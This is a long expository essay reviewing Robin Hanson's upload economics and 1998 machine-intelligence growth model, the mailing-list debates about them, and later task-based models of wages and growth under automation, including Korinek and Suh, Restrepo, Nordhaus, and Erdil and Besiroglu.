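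Robert Bradbury (2000), in *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, objected that the first suitable computers would fill a room and use a great deal of electricity. He expected it to take 10 to 15 years before running an upload cost less than feeding a person. But an employer compares the cost of an upload with a person's wage. At a wage of $100,000, the lawyer's first copy is worth making once its hardware costs less than about $700,000, even if the hardware lasts only ten years. Suppose the hardware starts at $100 million, the budget Bradbury quoted for IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer, and halves in price every two years. Bradbury's objection then supports a long wait followed by a quick change, because the price takes about 14 years to reach $700,000 but less than four more to reach $200,000.

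He also thought that human labour might get cheaper first, or that people with computer aids would be hard to compete with. Hanson answered that wages had risen for centuries while computers had been getting cheaper for decades, and that almost any device that made people more productive would make uploads more productive too.

The writer Damien Broderick had raised the question of hardware cost in 1998, when he suggested that the world would look very different if an upload needed a supercomputer than if it fitted in a grain of sand. Hanson replied that this would change the size of the population and perhaps its speed, but that wages would still fall to subsistence. He was right about the direction of wages, but the price of the hardware still determines whether a human could live on an upload's subsistence wage.

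Billy Brown (2000), in *Upload Economics*, doubted that copying an upload would be cheap, and guessed that it would take specialists weeks or months with present technology. Hanson distinguished between scanning a brain, which would be a lot of work, and copying the resulting software onto another identical computer, which would be easy. This is a good answer as long as uploads run on standard hardware.

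Several objections concerned demand. Bradbury asked what use anyone would have for 15,000 copies of one accountant, and pointed out that 3,000 copied scriptwriters might need 3,000 directors. Hanson accepted that rapid change would make adaptability more valuable, but did not think this affected his conclusion. A shortage of directors raises their pay, which gives someone a reason to copy a director or train a scriptwriter to direct, so the shortage lasts only as long as the training. Lack of variety is a harder problem, and Hanson concedes in the essay that a large family of similar minds may do badly in creative work. He suggests that similarity could be an advantage in contract law, because the whole family can share a reputation.

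Bradbury also imagined environmental campaigners persuading customers to insist on services from real people. Hanson thought such preferences could matter in a few cases, but that customers would abandon them when a person cost $50,000 a year and an upload cost $500. Customers pay extra for some human services, such as live performance, so a few people might keep good jobs, but it is hard to see how most could.

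In *Uploaded memories*, Anders Sandberg (1999) argued that even a rush to colonise the solar system would need relatively few uploads, because most of the work would be routine. Complex fields such as law and consulting would need more, but he expected people in those fields to spread into new activities where competition was weaker. Hanson took this to mean that future economies would have less need for intelligent labour, which he thought unlikely.

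Hanson preferred to compare the growth rates of the economy and the population. The economy had recently doubled about every 15 years, faster than people could produce highly trained children, so incomes rose. For thousands of years before that, it had doubled about every 900 years, population had kept up easily, and most people had lived near subsistence. He argued that uploads could copy themselves faster than the economy could grow, even if it doubled every year, so Malthus's equilibrium would return.

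Brown (1999), in *Uploaded memories*, questioned this comparison. He asked whether the economy could grow as fast as uploads could reproduce if it consisted mostly of information and services. Perhaps it could for a time. But uploads are information too, so faster computer production would speed up copying along with everything else. Income per copy would keep rising only if something limited copying, such as law or a shortage of people willing to make copies.

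Brown also suggested that a single upgraded mind might do thousands of jobs at once and grow rich, though this could last only until somebody copied it. He later objected that Hanson had counted uploads as workers but not as customers. Hanson replied that including their spending gives the same result, and referred him to the 1998 growth model. In the Cobb-Douglas example, uploads and their lenders spend all their income, and the wage still falls by four-fifths.

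The essay's weakest premise is that uploads would arrive before artificial intelligence could fill the available jobs. Hanson conceded to Bradbury that the reverse might happen, and he had remarked in the essay that existing hardware might be enough for a slow artificial contract lawyer. Computers have since learned to reason and use language without anyone copying a human brain. The loan calculation applies to any worker that people can copy, but an artificial worker need not have a minimum acceptable income, and its owner may decide whether to copy it.

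### Agreements, taxes and minimum wages

Hanson's essay argues that falling income per copy would not be bad from the uploads' point of view, because they would have chosen to have many poorer copies instead of one rich one. Hal Finney (2000), in *Upload Economics*, thought this did not follow. Every upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. Yet each could still find it worthwhile to make one or two more copies, and together they would produce the poorer world.

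Hanson replied that this was a *pecuniary externality*, an effect on other people that works only through prices. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, an additional copy who earns $20,000 a year slightly lowers every other worker's pay. Together those workers lose $6,000 a year, which goes to the owners of ordinary capital, so total income rises by the copy's own $20,000. Hanson is therefore right that copying causes no net loss, but uploads who own no capital can still make one another poorer, as Finney argued.

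Uploads could try to agree to make fewer copies. If all lawyers insisted on an income of $20,000 after interest, the wage would be $30,000. But anyone could create a copy who was happy with $10,000, offer its services for $29,000 and keep the difference. An agreement would have to include every upload able to learn law, in every country, and anyone a company might scan later. A single family could limit its numbers more easily, but this would keep its pay high only while no other family could do the work as well.

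Individuals with savings can still protect themselves, though doing so doesn't raise anyone's wage. Hanson pointed out in 1999 that someone who limited their own copying could turn a nest egg into a fortune and leave a few very rich descendants.

Governments could change the wage, though the results are sometimes surprising. The table uses the original example and assumes that the amount of ordinary capital stays the same:

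| Rule | Wage | Income left after interest, tax and payments | Number of workers (no rule = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100 |
| Each copy pays a tax of $5,000 a year | $25,000 | $10,000 | 48 |
| Each copy receives $5,000 a year | $15,000 | $10,000 | 261 |
| Minimum wage of $30,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | 26 |

The tax makes copying less attractive, so the wage rises by $5,000. The remaining copies are no worse off, and human workers in the same trade gain. A payment to every copy instead lets uploads accept a lower wage, so they multiply until each is back at $10,000. Finney had asked what would happen if political redistribution included uploads. Hanson answered that some redistribution would leave every creature better off, but equal payments to everyone, including new copies, would not. A workable scheme would have to avoid rewarding people for making more copies.

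Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that, awkwardly, this takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person. After the bioethicist James Hughes called the essay a "dismal, elitist utopia", he and Hanson argued over redistribution in 2006. Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, a basic income and limits on copying. Hanson asked who would count as poor, since a family with a million copies might be very rich in total although each member had almost nothing.

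They also disagreed about whether it mattered that limits on copying would prevent people from existing. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so a government could reasonably restrict reproduction. Hanson thought it was good to create someone with a life worth living, so preventing vast numbers of such lives was a great moral loss. A reader who agrees with Hughes can regard the last row of the table as a success, but Hanson would count the missing three-quarters of the workers heavily against it.

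A minimum wage would also be hard to enforce. Hanson gave the example of an upload who needs 10,000 employees when hardware costs $1 a year for each and the legal wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law costs $1 million a year. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself costs $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to report him. Inspectors would have to check every computer able to run an upload, and the rule would have to apply in every country. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, and thought that better surveillance might make enforcement affordable. Finney had earlier predicted that voters would restrict uploads to protect their jobs. In reply, Hanson asked how hard other nations would try to stop a country that was making most of its citizens rich by allowing uploads.

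Lending rules could also limit copying. Bankrupt uploads could lose their hardware, and a list member thought this violated their right to life. Hanson agreed that a society might forbid such evictions. Lenders would then make fewer loans and people would create fewer uploads, which might slow the economy somewhat. He asked whether it is better to create a life and later have to end it, or never to create it.

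### Uploads as property

The lawyer in the essay decides for herself whether to make a copy. If a company owned her, the company would decide, and the lowest income the copy would accept would matter only if an unhappy copy worked badly. In the example, the copy might need only $1,000 a year for power and repairs. The company would make copies until earnings fell to $11,000 each, and the copies would receive only their upkeep.

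Competition would lower even that figure as hardware became cheaper. Hanson thought the first company might charge more for a while if it owned technology that was hard to imitate, but that prices would fall once competitors found substitutes. The company's customers and shareholders would then receive the gains that a free upload might have spent on itself.

Bradbury expected many people to object that this was slavery. Hanson replied that they might not notice. The first upload could be a patient whose frozen brain was legally dead, and the company could stop its uploads from talking to ordinary people, so that customers saw only useful software. He thought a company planning to sell billions of copies would choose someone "meek", who would do the job, live modestly and accept being switched off. He added that this might not be right, but that people could be "remarkably blind" when it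 suited them.

The 1994 essay advised against treating uploads as property, partly for the safety of everyone else. Hanson observed that revolts are more common among groups, including slaves, who live apart from the rest of society. He thought uploads would be less likely to rebel if they lived and worked among ordinary people and used the same banks and markets. A company might also reduce the risk of revolt by choosing meek uploads as workers and not integrating them into society, which would be cheaper.

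## Hanson's 1998 growth model of machine intelligence

In his upload essay, Hanson argued that wages would fall and total wealth would rise, but he did not work out how quickly. He suggested a way to find out in a mailing-list post of 27 September 1998. He reasoned that the growth rate of the labour force limited economic growth, and that uploads or artificial intelligence would remove that limit. Growth would then depend on how quickly labour became more productive, which might mean how quickly computers improved.

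Three days later he had a model. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced that growth could easily become ten times faster while wages fell as fast as computer prices. The archived draft is a revised version titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson dates this version to October 1998.

### Workers at computer prices

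The model starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function with three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M stands for ordinary computers, which complement workers. K is all other capital, including education and training. Labour (L) is the sum of human workers (H) and machine workers (U). Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Labour's exponent is far below the usual 0.7 because Hanson counts the part of people's pay that rewards their education as a return on K.

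The exponents sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 71%. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns so that steady growth would be possible. They also rule out the growth NASA's team had in mind, in which factories multiply indefinitely without improving. Without technological progress, growth in this model would decline toward zero even with machine workers.

People can consume output or invest it:

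Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′)

C is consumption, P is the cost of a computer, and the primes mark additions per year. A computer can serve either as ordinary equipment or as a worker. Hanson assumed that P halves every two years, which is a continuous rate of decline of about 35% a year.

Anyone who buys a computer has to earn interest on the money and also make up for the computer's loss of value as newer ones get cheaper. A computer is therefore worth buying only if

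yearly earnings = (I + d) × P

where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. At 5% interest, a computer has to earn about 40% of its price each year. The $400,000 machine that capped wages at $20,000 in an earlier example would now have to earn about $159,000, because its owner could have waited for a cheaper one. Falling prices therefore protect wages at first, but not for long. After eight years the machine costs $25,000 and has to earn less than $10,000.

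Investors start to build machine workers when the earnings they require from each one fall to the human wage. Until then, wages rise with output per person. Afterwards, competition keeps the wage equal to (I + d) × P, so the wage halves every two years along with the price of computers, unless interest rates rise very rapidly.

The model implies how fast the gap between machine costs and human wages closes, but it doesn't forecast the date. With Hanson's numbers, wages rise by 2.8% a year while the cost of a machine worker falls by 35%. If a machine must earn a thousand times today's human wage to cover its cost, its required earnings will match the wage in about 18 years. A tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date by about six years.

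Joe Jenkins, a member of the mailing list, asked why Hanson had assumed that the machines would be slaves. Hanson answered that he hadn't, and that slavery would make no difference to the results. Whoever pays for a machine worker has to get the money back, either by owning the machine or by lending it the price and collecting repayments from its wages.

### From 4.3% to 45%

Before machine workers exist, the steady growth rate is

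growth = (g + α × n + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ)

where g is the growth of general technology, which Hanson put at 1% a year, and n is population growth, 1.5%. This gives

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3%

Once machines can do any job, investors can buy labour at computer prices. Labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from the population term to the computer term, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%

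Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The growth rates are instantaneous, so 45% compounds to about 57% over a year. The numerator of the fraction becomes five times larger because cheaper computers now improve a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth. The denominator falls by half because investment can now increase the number of workers as well as equipment, so each improvement in technology leads to more growth.

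Ten years of steady growth would have these results:

| | Without machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 1.5 times as large | 90 times as large |
| Number of workers, human and machine | 1.2 times | 2,900 times |
| Wage per worker | 1.3 times | One thirty-second |
| Output per human | 1.3 times | 78 times |

If the human population keeps a constant share of all capital, its average income rises 78-fold. People who live on their wages lose nearly all their income, because human workers' share of output falls from 25% to about 0.01%.

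Hanson described his parameters as conservative, which is fair for the exponents. Raising all three by 20%, and slowing general technological progress so that growth without machine workers stays the same, cuts the new doubling time to less than six months. Growth theorists often assume constant or even increasing returns, which would make the effect larger.

It is less clear that the assumption about computer prices is conservative. The formula gives very different answers if prices fall more slowly:

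| Computer prices | Growth without machine workers | Growth with machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

In Hanson's model, machine workers alone raise the growth rate by only about half. Most of the tenfold acceleration comes from applying the rapid improvement of computers to the whole labour force, and it lasts only as long as computers keep improving that fast.

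### Work that only people can do

Customers may want some services only from people, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. If this work keeps an exponent of 0.05, machines take over only the other 0.20. Output then grows 31% a year and doubles in 27 months. Human wages rise with output, at nearly 30% a year.

Wages would have to fall first, though. People who used to earn 25% of output would crowd into work that earns 5%, which would cut their pay by four-fifths relative to output. Even at the new growth rate, wages would take more than five years to make up that loss.

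Hanson also let people in the model choose their working hours, and assumed that they get some satisfaction from work itself as well as from leisure and consumption. When wages become negligible, people work less but don't stop. If they give leisure three times the weight of satisfaction from work, they still spend a quarter of their time working.

### Jobs taken over one at a time

In the simple model, machines become suitable for every job at once. Hanson's more realistic version ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers. At any moment, machines do the share b of jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, b rises.

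A computer replaces people in its own job but complements them in all the others, since doing one job better makes the others more valuable. The human wage reflects both effects:

wage = ρ × (1 − b) × Y/H

Here ρ is the combined exponent of all the jobs. The wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. Each further job lost therefore takes a larger rise in output to offset:

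| Share of jobs done by machines | Output per person needed to keep the original wage |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times the original |
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Ordinary growth can easily more than offset the wage losses in the early rows, so wages rise. Later, moving from 90% to 95% would halve wages unless output per person doubled in the meantime.

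The wage also equals the yearly cost of a computer times the number of computers one person is worth in the border job. If a person is never worth more than ten computers in any job, the wage can never exceed ten times that cost, and it eventually falls nearly as fast as computer prices. But if there are always some jobs in which people are worth vastly more than a computer, wages could keep rising for ever. Which case holds depends on what the hardest jobs are like, and the equations don't specify that.

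Machines could take over most jobs quickly. Hanson supposed that, when jobs are ranked by people's advantage over machines, the advantage is three times as large at the 75% mark as at the 25% mark, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. Machines then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in about four years. Output per person more than doubles, but people are left with a third as many kinds of job, so wages fall by about a fifth.

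In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published later in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. If many jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small rise floods them all. He expected brain emulations to produce a plateau, because they would be about as good as people at most tasks. In the four-year example, a perfectly flat plateau would shorten the change to about two years.

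The draft's last version separates hardware from software, and people's raw labour from their education. Only hardware gets cheaper especially fast, and the results for wages and population still hold. This version still assumes that investors can simply pay for the software for every job, which is the opposite of what Hanson's 1994 essay had assumed.

### Learning by doing

In the model so far, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. When Doug Bailey, another member of the list, suggested a model in which growth drives technology, Hanson replied that such models can produce almost any change in growth. He had avoided them so that nobody could accuse him of rigging his results. But he agreed that it would be interesting to try one, and he included one in the revised draft.

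In this variant, general technology improves as the world's total past output accumulates, and computers get cheaper as people build more of them. Doubling total past output raises technology by 17%. Doubling the number of computers ever built cuts their price by 46%. Hanson chose these rates to reproduce 1% technology growth and a two-year halving of computer prices. The growth rate is then

growth = α × n / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

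where φ = 0.23 is the learning exponent for general technology and ψ = 0.89 is the one for computers. With no machine workers, the bottom of this fraction is only 0.088, and growth is again 4.3%.

Learning makes the result extremely sensitive to automation. Moving one hundredth of output from human labour to computers subtracts 0.01/0.11, or 0.091, from 0.088, leaving a negative number. When Hanson lowered the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. In the standard model, the same change reduced it only to 14 years. At 0.24, which machines would reach by taking over only 4% of human work by value, there is no steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating.

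That threshold assumes that building computers is what makes them cheaper. If part of the fall in prices came from discoveries in physics or materials science that would have happened anyway, ψ should be lower. At 0.8, machines would have to take over about 14% of human work before growth began to accelerate without limit. That is still a small part of the economy, so the qualitative result holds even with a fairly large error in ψ. Awkwardly, the formula also implies that without machine workers, growth is proportional to population growth, so an economy with a constant population would not grow steadily at all.

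### From the upload essay to the equations

In the 1994 essay, people stop making copies when the wage falls to the least income a copy would accept plus interest on the copy's cost. The growth model replaces this threshold with (I + d) × P, where I is the interest rate, P is the price of hardware, and d is the rate at which that price falls. The new threshold accounts for falling hardware prices and leaves out the least income a copy would accept.

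Falling hardware prices slow the process at first. A copy that costs $200,000 pays $10,000 a year in interest, but its hardware also loses value at a rate of about $69,000 a year. If the copy insists on $10,000 for itself, copying stops when the wage falls to $89,000, rather than the $20,000 it would reach if hardware prices were constant. Eight years later the hardware costs $12,500 and the wage is down to $15,000.

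The model omits the essay's lowest acceptable income, so wages have no floor. They keep halving forever and eventually fall below the price of a machine's electricity. The model also replaces the essay's lenders, bankruptcies and debts with a single assumption that every investment earns the going rate of interest. Because every machine worker is the same, there is no longer any selection for people who accept low pay. The model therefore gives the exact rate at which wages fall towards subsistence, but it doesn't specify the subsistence level.

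Hanson also assumed that people can produce any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out. Steady growth in the model comes from better technology, so constant wear or a fixed construction delay would lower the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. They could still slow the transition considerably. For example, a chip factory might take two years to build, which is longer than the 18 months in which the economy would otherwise double.

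The main model also fixes the rate of technical progress. A world with thousands of times as many workers would presumably have more researchers, but in the model they don't speed up invention. The 45% growth rate therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion of the kind Good and Solomonoff described. Hanson acknowledged that this was one reason he had probably underestimated the effects. He also left out new kinds of jobs. Jenkins had suggested that societies might stop the process for political reasons. Hanson agreed that they might, but he wanted to work out first what would happen if they didn't.

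### Earlier jumps in growth

Many readers would reject the model because it predicts growth of 45% a year, which is far outside experience. Hanson argued in its defence that the world economy had sped up dramatically before. In June, three months before the growth model, Hanson (1998) had announced a study of these accelerations in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. Coefficient Giving credits him as the first to study economic output, and not just population, over such a long period.

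*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) fits two curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economist Brad De Long, who had worked them out from population figures, since income per person barely changed for most of history. The first curve adds together several economies, each growing at its own steady rate. The second, which Hanson preferred, lets an old way of producing and a new one complement each other, so the change between them can be gradual.

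| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

To project the next era, Hanson assumed that it would resemble one of the earlier ones. On the simple curve, past changes had shortened the doubling time by factors of roughly 4, 15, 150 and 270. The factor of 150 is for the change from the growth of animal brains to hunting. Dividing 15 years by each factor gives doubling times of four years, one year, five weeks and under three weeks. To estimate when the next era would begin, he assumed that the industrial era would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier eras had, which gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

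The growth-model draft relied on an earlier version of this study. Hanson reported its median projection as a doubling time of one to two years, starting around 2025. He warned that the uncertainties were large, and used the projection only to argue that nobody should dismiss the model's results without considering them. He also noticed that people who thought hardware was the main obstacle to machine intelligence favoured the same date.

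Four jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and it isn't obvious that the growth of animal brains belongs in the same series as the growth of economies. Hanson tested his curves by fitting them to the data before 1900. The simple curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred curve predicted only 22-fold growth, yet it also gave the most startling forecast, a future doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

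### The projection against growth in 2026

No such acceleration has begun. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The OECD expects 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At 3.2% a year, output doubles in 22 years, whereas doubling in one to two years would require annual growth of 41% to 100%.

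A median date leaves an even chance that the change comes later, so missing it doesn't refute the idea of a future era. The evidence is worse for the preferred curve, which has the industrial economy overtaking the older one in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between their two rates, at about 5.5% a year and rising. Actual growth has been well below that. Hanson himself had observed in IEEE Spectrum that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of acceleration.

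His later projections are further off and more extreme. The IEEE Spectrum article suggested that the next era might come by around 2075 and double output in a week to a month. It based this on earlier eras, each 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected an economy that doubles every month or faster "within a century or so". A reader complained that this wasn't much of a prediction, since most people would be dead before they could check it, but admired the 45% figure as a far bolder forecast for the next decade or two.

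The 45% is the growth rate of an economy in which machines can do nearly all the work, which they are far from doing, and not a forecast for a particular decade. According to Xinhua, the OECD found that fewer than one person in ten uses artificial intelligence every day, and that most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it. The OECD estimates that wider use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. In Hanson's main formula, assuming computer prices still halve every two years, machines would add that much to growth by taking over 1% to 3% of human work.

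## How models after 2000 restated the claims about wages and growth

Hanson ranked jobs by people's advantage over computers, and had computers take over jobs higher in the ranking as they got cheaper. Most growth models of machine labour since then refine this idea by dividing work into tasks and calculating how wages and output change as machines become able to do more of them. Some of the people who built these models had read Good, Simon, Moravec or Hanson, while others reached similar conclusions from ordinary growth theory.

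### When wages follow the cost of machines

In Hanson's model, the wage eventually equals the yearly cost of a machine worker. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) derive a similar condition from a model that divides work into tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for machines that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a cut-off, which rises as computers improve, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

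In an automated task, one unit of capital does the work of one person. At first, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital does. As the cut-off rises, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. Once the automated share of tasks reaches

K / (K + L)

too little human-only work is left to go round. Some people then compete with machines in automated tasks, and the wage equals the return on a unit of capital.

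The table applies this model to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1:

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

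In the model, wages more than quadruple before they fall. Early automation puts abundant capital to use, and the extra output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once machines do about 70% of tasks, the crowding of workers into the remaining ones outweighs this benefit. Stronger complementarity between tasks delays the fall but makes it more sudden. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, the fall begins when machines do about 83% of tasks, and wages then drop by about 85%.

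The table keeps capital fixed, but automation also makes investment more profitable. With 100 units of capital per worker, wages would not reach their floor until machines did 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and saving. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If some tasks always remain for people, the result depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining ones:

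| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, and the wage equals the return on capital |

Up to 9%, faster automation raises wages faster because it gives plentiful capital more to do. Beyond that, capital can't keep up.

This endless supply of harder tasks may not exist. If the human brain's limits cap how difficult human tasks can be, machines eventually reach that cap, and the wage falls to the return on capital however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth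 year, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

New occupations don't keep wages from falling in this model. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. This new job consists of old tasks, such as deciding what result one wants, reading the output and judging it. Nilsson made a similar point in 1984, when he distinguished an increase in work from an increase in jobs for people.

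Reserving some jobs for people by law or custom, perhaps those of priests and judges, can keep wages growing. This reduces output only slightly at first, but an economy that limits automation to maximise wage growth eventually gives up almost all the output it could have produced.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives a more general formula for the wage once machines can do all essential work:

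wage = A × computing power needed to do the person's work

A is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. If replacing an accountant takes ten units, and each unit produces $3,000 a year, the accountant earns $30,000 a year, because employing a person frees ten units for something else. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as live performance. Their pay also has to stay below the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere, or it would be worth automating their work.

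Wages halve every two years forever in Hanson's model but settle at a constant level in Restrepo's. In Hanson's model, half of output depends on ordinary capital and education, which improve much more slowly than computers, so machine labour keeps getting cheaper relative to goods. In Restrepo's, computers do all the essential work, so any improvement that makes machine labour cheaper makes goods cheaper too. For example, if software improves until every task needs half as much computing power, a worker replaces half as many units of computing power, but each unit produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same.

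Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level in an economy without such machines. If a representative group of workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to, the move would raise total output. That is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, so their wages in the economy with AI must be at least as high.

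The workers in this zone need only their own skills, so the proof avoids the problem that undermined Simon's, in which automatic factories drove up the interest rate that other employers paid for capital. If the zone also needs land, its residents have to outbid the machines' owners for it. Restrepo notes that the total of wages and rents would still rise, but this doesn't help people who own no land.

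The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is compatible with this proof. In the first table, the wage falls by almost four-fifths from its peak, but it ends exactly where it began, at the level of an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from many machines, so they would notice the fall more than they would notice that wages were no lower than in a world without machines.

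The proof also concerns total wages, so some workers' wages can still fall. If computing power is scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a breakthrough can automate the last task that a group of workers did better than machines, and their pay drops immediately.

In either case, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows, though this might take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one brain, so the computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 people. If computing power doubled every year, it would match that of four billion workers in 15 to 22 years.

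Korinek and Suh cite Good and Moravec, but Restrepo cites none of the early writers. Economists therefore appear to reach the wage cap whenever they assume that machines can do every job.

### What accumulable labour does to growth

In 1998, the year of Hanson's draft, Joseph Zeira published an important early task model in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. It covers inventions that save labour but require more capital. A firm gains from such a machine only if the wages saved exceed the cost of the extra capital. A machine that does one person's job for $10,000 a year is worth buying where workers earn $30,000, but not where they earn $3,000. Rich countries therefore mechanise first, which widens their lead.

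In a related model, Zeira lets the number of machines grow without limit. High wages encourage firms to install machines, and the machines raise wages further, so growth continues once it starts. Zeira used this comparison between wages and machine costs to explain how economies escape poverty, which can happen as long as people still have valuable work to do, while Hanson used it to predict when people would lose their jobs.

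In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) starts from the early texts. He quotes Good's definition and discusses Simon, who expected that computers would do anything a person could and that productivity would not rise much faster than before. Nordhaus thinks these forecasts conflict, because such computers would probably make productivity grow much faster.

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates without limit if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one and capital keeps improving. Capital's share of income rises towards 100%. As output grows, people can invest in more capital, which is then the input that matters most. With an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years. Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that this happens even with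 a constant rate of innovation.

Wages accelerate too, growing by 200% in year 80. In this production function, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power of 1/1.25, or 0.8. When output per worker is 100 times as large, the wage is about 40 times as large, although labour's share of income has fallen by 60%. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, the exponent would be zero and wages would not rise. Much of the disagreement about wages is therefore about whether machines become perfect substitutes for people or only very good ones.

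Nordhaus looked for six signs of an approaching singularity in American data up to about 2015:

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour exceeds one | Unclear, since estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
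| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Faulty statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | No |

Nordhaus extended the two favourable trends and estimated that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. He also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from products that were improving quickly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

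These results are good evidence against a gradual acceleration that had already begun, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's model, in which growth stays steady until machine workers become as cheap as people, and then jumps. Under that model, the tests would have found nothing unusual shortly before the jump.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite Hanson's model and ask what would produce growth of 30% a year. If machines can do all work, including research, growth accelerates without limit when

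β + r > 1

Here β measures the returns to investing in machines and equipment. If β is 1, doubling both doubles output, and if β is lower, output less than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu put r, the returns to research, at about 0.32 for the American economy, so β has to exceed 0.68 for growth to keep accelerating. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so growth in his model would have kept accelerating if his machines had also done research.

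Growth can also be very fast without any new technology if machine workers are cheap enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, an economy grows by more than 30% a year if

cost per machine worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest:

| Share of output saved | Highest cost per machine worker |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5,600 |
| 20% | $15,000 |
| 30% | $27,000 |
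| 40% | $41,000 |

They estimated that hardware equivalent to a human brain cost about $15,000, which just meets the condition at an ordinary saving rate. If a brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, the cost is $150,000 and the condition fails. But they expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would make up for the tenfold error in about eight years.

Their estimate leaves out robot bodies. Adding an industrial robot, which they say typically costs $100,000, would raise the required saving rate to over 80%. If each robot replaced three shifts of workers, the rate would fall to about 40%, which is high but has precedents in East Asia. Fast growth is therefore much easier for office work than for physical work, unless robots become far cheaper.

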